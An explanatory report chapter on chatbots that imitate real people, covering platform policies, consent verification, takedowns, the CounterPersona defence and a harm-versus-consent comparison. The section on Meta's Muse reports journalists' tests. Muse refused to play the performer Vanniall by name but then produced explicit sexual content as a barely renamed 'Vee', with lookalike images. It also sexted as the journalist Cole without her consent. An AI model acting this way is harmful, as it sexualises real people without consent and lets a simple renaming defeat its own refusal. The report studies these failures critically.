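| Protection of dignity after death (Germany) | In force | Dignity | Only to bots of the dead, and probably only degrading ones |

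## What do platforms and AI models allow, and what could they check?

The woman in the example probably breaks no law by keeping a private bot of her ex, but she may break the rules of the company whose model she uses. She accepted those rules when she opened an account. Her ex is not a party to them, so he can complain to the company but usually cannot make it act.

### Consent, deception and sexual content in company rules

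Character.ai's rule depends mainly on consent. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, quotes the company's community guidelines in *Impersonation Prohibition*. They prohibit impersonating "public figures or private individuals" and using anyone's name, likeness or persona "without permission or outside of permissible contexts". The clause makes no exception for a bot that only its maker can open, so the woman's bot seems to break it. But the guidelines do not define "permissible contexts", and the company could decide that saying goodbye to an ex is one. ConductAtlas recorded the quoted wording in May 2026, and its *Character.AI Community Guidelines* shows the same text on 21 October.

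The company has not enforced its ban on impersonation very strictly. In an earlier test, described in Futurism's *Waking Up the Moderators*, an adult account could open bots of real people such as Jeff Bezos and Billie Eilish, but accounts registered to teenagers could not. The company could evidently identify some bots of real people, but it blocked them only for teenagers, even though Bezos and Eilish are unlikely to have given permission.

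The main rule in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibits using someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". The ex has not consented, but the woman knows that she is talking to an AI, so her bot probably complies. The policies also prohibit "non-consensual intimate content", which might cover a sexual bot, though they do not specify whether text counts. The privacy clause could cause her more trouble, because it prohibits compromising other people's privacy, for example by profiling their private or sensitive information without authorisation. A persona skill made from four years of messages is a profile in the ordinary sense of the word.

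These policies tell users what they may do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how its models should behave and which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models "do not yet fully reflect" these principles, so a user cannot predict from the documents alone whether ChatGPT will agree to play an ex. If she shares a customised version of ChatGPT that imitates him, OpenAI's *Service terms* make her "solely responsible" for what she uploads and for the output based on it. Those terms apply only between her and OpenAI, so they do not bind her ex.

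Anthropic's rules, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, forbid using its models to "convince a natural person that they are communicating with a natural person", which the woman's bot does not do. They also forbid violating privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws", but this may add little protection where the law exempts personal use. The rules separately prohibit misusing private information such as health data, so she might break them by uploading what her ex wrote about his sister's medication.

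In 2025, Reuters found dozens of flirtatious chatbots on Meta's platforms that imitated celebrities without their permission. According to TechRound, a Meta spokesperson replied that the company permits public figures in AI images, but admitted that the bots should not have produced sexual content. The spokesperson treated the sexual content as the problem, not the missing permission, and was discussing celebrities rather than private people.

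Some smaller platforms have stricter rules. Cantina's *Community Guidelines and Policies* require "express consent" for bots that impersonate real individuals. JanitorAI's *Harassment* policy bans content that "depicts or attempts to recreate real private individuals", with no exception for people who consent. It allows depictions of celebrities but not of influencers, streamers or sex workers. JanitorAI was one of the two platforms where the Massachusetts stalker published bots of a professor.

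### Muse and the "fictional" performer

Meta's chatbot Muse, which is for adults, allows sexual conversations. *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People* (Cole, 2026) describes tests by Vanniall, an adult performer in New York. Some fans had told her they used chatbots to practise talking to her, so she posed as a fan who wanted to rehearse meeting her at a convention.

She first asked Muse what Vanniall was like. Its answer mentioned that Vanniall had complained about Meta's double standard on sexual content and had been fighting deepfakes of herself. Despite her opposition to such copies, Muse then agreed to play her in a friendly, non-sexual way and to add a new image to every reply.

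Muse did refuse the next two requests. The "fan" wrote that Vanniall shouldn't say no to anything, and Muse replied that it would not set up a real person that way. The fan then suggested that Muse look up what she does in her work and let the character consent on that basis. Muse answered, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." This was sensible, because someone who agrees to perform on camera has not agreed to sex with a fan.

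But Muse was willing to play a fictional version of Vanniall. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* reports that she proposed a character called Vee, based on herself, and Muse agreed on condition that Vee had a different identity and appearance. The images it generated still looked almost identical to Vanniall, and Muse said it had drawn on photos from her website and professional shoots. Vee wore the necklace in which Vanniall carries her dead kitten's ashes. Within a few exchanges Vee was making sexual advances, and Muse then described an explicit encounter at the convention booth, to which she enthusiastically consented.

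Vanniall had based the scene partly on a real incident. A drunk fan at a convention had gripped her and started pulling her towards the bathrooms, and let go only when she mentioned security. She wanted to see whether Muse would discourage a user who behaved like this, but it encouraged him.

When she pointed out the resemblance, Muse replied that Vee was essentially indistinguishable from her. Chatbots often agree with users who challenge them, so this reply is weak evidence, but the photos and the necklace are stronger evidence.

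Cole, the journalist, then tried it on herself, using an account with little information about her beyond her email address. She told Muse to play her at a party where she was attracted to a stranger. It began flirting at once, became explicit after a few prompts and generated an image based on her public headshot, which she had not supplied. When she asked whether the real Cole would approve, Muse replied that she probably would not. The model could predict her objection when asked, but had not acted on that prediction beforehand.

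According to IBTimes UK, Meta said in its defence that Muse is meant for users aged 18 and over, that private adult conversations run on a secure virtual machine, and that it does not block legal adult behaviour. These measures may protect children and the user's privacy, but they do nothing for the woman the user is imitating. Meta had also faced an objection over consent in July, when it paused a feature for generating images of people with public Instagram accounts three days after announcing it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA had said that the feature lacked clear consent requirements.

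In Vanniall's test, the refusal seems to have been prompted more by her name than by the request to imitate her. The user still had her in mind when the character was called Vee, and according to Lancaster, whom the user has in mind determines whom a copy represents. JanitorAI's policy rules out "slight name changes" and "fictional framing" when the person remains identifiable. Muse had the information to apply such a rule, because the user had told it whom Vee was based on.

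Cole's test points to a different fault, because she asked Muse to play her without presenting the request as fiction, and it complied. Two tests are too few to show how often Muse fails in either way. But neither required technical skill, so an ordinary user could probably get the same results.

### Why a model cannot verify consent

Vanniall and Cole were both imitating themselves, so the person imitated had agreed to each test. Muse could not verify this. Even if Vanniall had typed that she was Vanniall and consented, a fan could have typed the same words. A user can also invent a message in which an ex agrees to be imitated, or paste in a real one in which he agreed to something else. The model has only what the user supplies and what it can find online, and a search will not show whether a private individual agreed in a private conversation.

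A company can do more than its model. Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback* reports that people must submit a government ID and a short video selfie to use YouTube's tool for finding their likenesses in videos. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* describes controls on how OpenAI's video generator uses people's likenesses. Checks like these suit faces because a company can compare a selfie with a picture, but a text bot called "bean" gives it nothing to compare the selfie with.

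According to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*, Anthropic may ask some users for biometric data and official identification. This could confirm that someone who wants a bot of herself is who she claims to be, and it could help trace a bot's maker after a complaint. It would not show whether anyone else she asks the bot to imitate has consented.

To verify the ex's consent, the company would have to contact him. If he had blocked the woman's number, the company would be delivering a message from her that he had tried to avoid. A stalker could use such requests to reach someone who had moved to escape. The ex would also learn that the woman wanted a bot of him, which may be most of what would upset him. A company that took consent seriously might do better to treat the lack of proof as a refusal, at least for sexual or public bots, and not offer to contact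 the person.

### Blocked names and takedown requests

Character.ai's list of blocked characters can stop users from publishing another bot under a name that has already caused a complaint. It works best for rare names and exact spellings. Blocking every real person's name would leave users with few names for their characters, and they could still imitate someone under a nickname.

A more ambitious filter would try to judge from the whole profile whether a character imitates a real private individual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users create 200,000 characters a day, that 1,000 of these imitate private individuals, and that the filter catches 90 per cent of the imitations and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. It would flag 900 imitations and 3,980 other characters, so fewer than one in five flagged characters would be an imitation. Moderators would have to sort them, but they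 could not tell from a profile such as "Emma from accounting, hates Mondays" whether Emma exists.

When platforms remove bots only on request, the person imitated or someone who recognises them has to find the bot first. Character.ai deleted the bots of Jennifer Crecente and Molly Russell only after someone alerted it. Companies could find and remove public bots much faster, for example by letting relatives report them without an account and by searching for similar bots after each complaint. Four users had separately made bots of Sewell Setzer, so deleting only the one reported would have left three.

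The complaint form also has to cover text. Google has a process for people whose likeness another user has generated without their explicit consent, but it covers images and videos made with the Gemini app, so the ex could not use it against a bot that only writes like him.

A better reporting form doesn't help people who don't know that a bot imitates them. A company could notify people when it suspects that a private bot imitates them, but it would often have no address for them or contact the wrong person, and the notice would cause distress that secrecy had prevented. Someone who judges these bots only by the harm they cause would usually oppose such a notice. Someone who thinks the person imitated has a right to decide might welcome it, although the bot would already exist by then.

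### Limits on imported chat logs

A company could restrict the material users upload to build a companion, rather than the character itself. It could refuse chat exports, accept only the messages that the user wrote, or remove names, health details and anything about third parties before the model processes the rest. Two platforms already have related rules. Another excerpt from Character.ai's guidelines, recorded by ConductAtlas, tells users to keep other people's personal information private, and JanitorAI prohibits sharing personal conversations without explicit permission.

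Such limits work even if nobody discovers the bot. They would keep details of the sister's medication and Daniel's secret off the company's servers. They would also make the copy less like the woman's ex, since she could no longer supply his side of the conversation.

But people also paste in conversations for good reasons, such as getting help to understand a hurtful message or document threats. A general assistant that rejected every message by another person couldn't help them. A narrower limit on building a persona from the log would still allow these uses. The woman could get around this limit by retyping his best lines, or by running a persona skill with a downloaded model on her own computer, where no company would see the messages or the bot.

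### CounterPersona

In *CounterPersona*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2027) tried to give people a defence against being imitated. Unlike the defences that Xiang and colleagues tested, their method is meant for someone whose old messages another person already has. It leaves those messages unchanged and adds new ones that suggest a different personality.

A model first reads the person's existing messages and assigns them one of two opposite values on each of 16 traits. Ten concern personality, such as compassion and orderliness, and six concern communication, such as preciseness. If *o*<sub>d</sub> is the value for trait *d*, coded as 0 or 1, the target is its opposite:

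*t*<sub>d</sub> = 1 − *o*<sub>d</sub>

A courteous, empathic and diligent person thus becomes blunt, detached and inclined to procrastinate.

The method then sorts the 16 reversed traits into six groups of at most three, so that one sentence or chat turn can express a whole group. A model scores each pair of traits from 0 to 5 for how naturally a single remark could show both. The program subtracts 3 from each score and chooses the grouping with the highest total over all pairs that share a group, so pairs that score below 3 lower the total. Bluntness and detachment would probably go together well, since "Not my problem, ask someone else" expresses both.

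Finally, a model writes new messages around these groups and revises them so that the behaviour looks like a lasting habit rather than a one-off. In the experiments, the additions made up about a fifth of the enlarged archive.

Wang and colleagues used ten fictional people from a collection of role-play chats and ten real employees from the emails of the energy company Enron. They made skills from each archive with and without the additions, using four distillation tools and repeating everything three times. Three AI judges then rated how much the two versions differed in personality and behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100.

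| What the researchers added | Role-play chats | Enron emails |
|---|---|---|
| Other people's messages | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| Ordinary new messages | 23.6 | 20.1 |
| Messages by a model told simply to act differently | 19.8 | 21.6 |
| A random set of traits, expressed by the same method | 53.4 | Not tested |
| CounterPersona | 64.2 | 43.5 |

The added messages clearly changed the skills, though less for real emails than for invented chats. Much of the effect does not depend on reversing the person's traits, since a random personality scored 53.4. Expressing some personality strongly and consistently in the added messages seems to matter most.

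Someone who suspects such additions can try to filter them out. The researchers tested this on one fictional person's role-play profile, for which the score was 60.9 without filtering. When they told the tools to ignore unnatural or unsupported content, the average fell to 40.0, with one tool at 10.9 and another at 68.9. A statistical filter removed 77 per cent of the added text and 28 per cent of the genuine text, but reduced the score only to 47.3. The defence therefore seems fairly hard to remove automatically, based on this single profile.

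All these scores measure how much the two skills differ, not how badly the second one imitates the person. No friend or colleague judged either skill. AI judges found the added emails almost as natural as the real ones, but someone who had known the sender for years might notice at once. The method also targets personality and style, so the old messages about his sister would remain in the archive and could still end up in the skill.

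For the ex-boyfriend, the practical obstacles are larger. For new messages to make up 20% of the archive, he would have to add a quarter as much text as it already holds. After four years of messages, that means sending roughly another year's worth, written in a voice unlike his own, to a woman he had left. He would also have to suspect that she was making a bot, and she could defeat the effort by using only the messages from before the break-up.

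The researchers had a different case in mind, an employee whose company may turn their work records into a skill. That employee is still writing emails and may well know about the plan. But real colleagues read those emails, and a careful engineer who spends months sounding careless and rude to make a future copy inaccurate may be fired before the company creates one.

### Character.ai in bankruptcy

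A company's rules protect people only as long as someone follows them, and the people responsible for following Character.ai's rules may change. On 24 October, Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the company had announced its Chapter 11 bankruptcy filing the week before.

Chapter 11 of the American bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it reorganises its debts or sells assets under court supervision. It also pauses most lawsuits over events before the bankruptcy filing. A parent seeking compensation for a bot published before the filing would probably have to submit a claim alongside the company's other creditors.

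Users' chats could be among the assets because they are useful for training other models, but it is unclear whether the company will try to sell them. A worried user can at least try to delete her chats and account before any sale. The people she wrote about have no account and would not receive a notice.

A buyer looking for training data would hardly care who "bean" was, so the risk to any one person in the chats is small. It would grow if the data leaked from the buyer and somebody made it searchable, since an acquaintance could recognise the man from a nickname, a home town and a sister's illness. Routinely deleting old chats would prevent this, while removing names from them would not. Unlike a takedown system, deletion also protects people who never learn that a bot of them existed.

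### Five requests under two rules

A company that wanted a single principle could choose a harm rule or a consent rule. The harm rule in the table allows an imitation unless there is a serious risk of harm to someone, including the user. The consent rule allows an imitation only if the person being imitated agreed to it, or, if they are dead, agreed before they died.

| Request | Harm rule | Consent rule |
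|---|---|---|
| Rehearse an apology to an ex | Allow | Refuse unless the ex agreed |
| Carry on a daily romance with a bot of an ex | Allow at first, but watch for dependence | Refuse unless the ex agreed |
| Sexual chats with a bot of a crush | Uncertain; refuse if the bot has explicit images or the user pursues the real person | Refuse unless the crush agreed |
| Talk to a dead parent | Allow, with care for the user's grief | Refuse unless the parent agreed |
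| Publish a bot of a murder victim | Refuse, because relatives may find it | Refuse unless the victim agreed |

The rules clearly agree only on the case of the murder victim. Even in that case, the result would be different if the parents wanted a public memorial and the company accepted the family's consent in place of the victim's.

The consent rule seems hardest to justify when a user wants to practise apologising to her ex. She wants to treat him better, and she could hardly ask his permission without starting the conversation she is practising for. A model could avoid most of the problem by playing someone in his position who has reason to be hurt, without using his name or messages. That would probably be enough, since she needs to hear how an apology might go wrong, which doesn't require copying his writing style.

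The same rule would prevent a daughter from using a chatbot to hear her late mother's favourite sayings. Allowing the closest relatives to consent would help her, but her brother may object, and the model cannot check who her relatives are. Under the harm rule, the company would let her talk to the bot privately and apply stricter limits if she wanted to publish it.

In the case of the daily romance, the harm rule requires the company to judge how the user is doing. Forty evenings with the bot may help her let go of the person it imitates, or may keep her from doing so. The company can see how often she logs in but not whether she has stopped seeing her friends, and it earns money if she keeps using the bot. Under the consent rule, the company would not need to watch her so closely, but it would also refuse someone who needed the bot for only a week.

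The harm rule is least satisfying in the case of the crush. If the crush never finds out and the user never acts on the chats, there may be no harm, although many people would find this the most objectionable of the private bots. The company also cannot know in advance which users will keep the chats to themselves. The user loses little if he is refused, because he can have the same conversation with an invented character. If he insists that the character look, talk and dress like his classmate, he wants the classmate, and a model that gives her another name repeats Muse's mistake with Vee.
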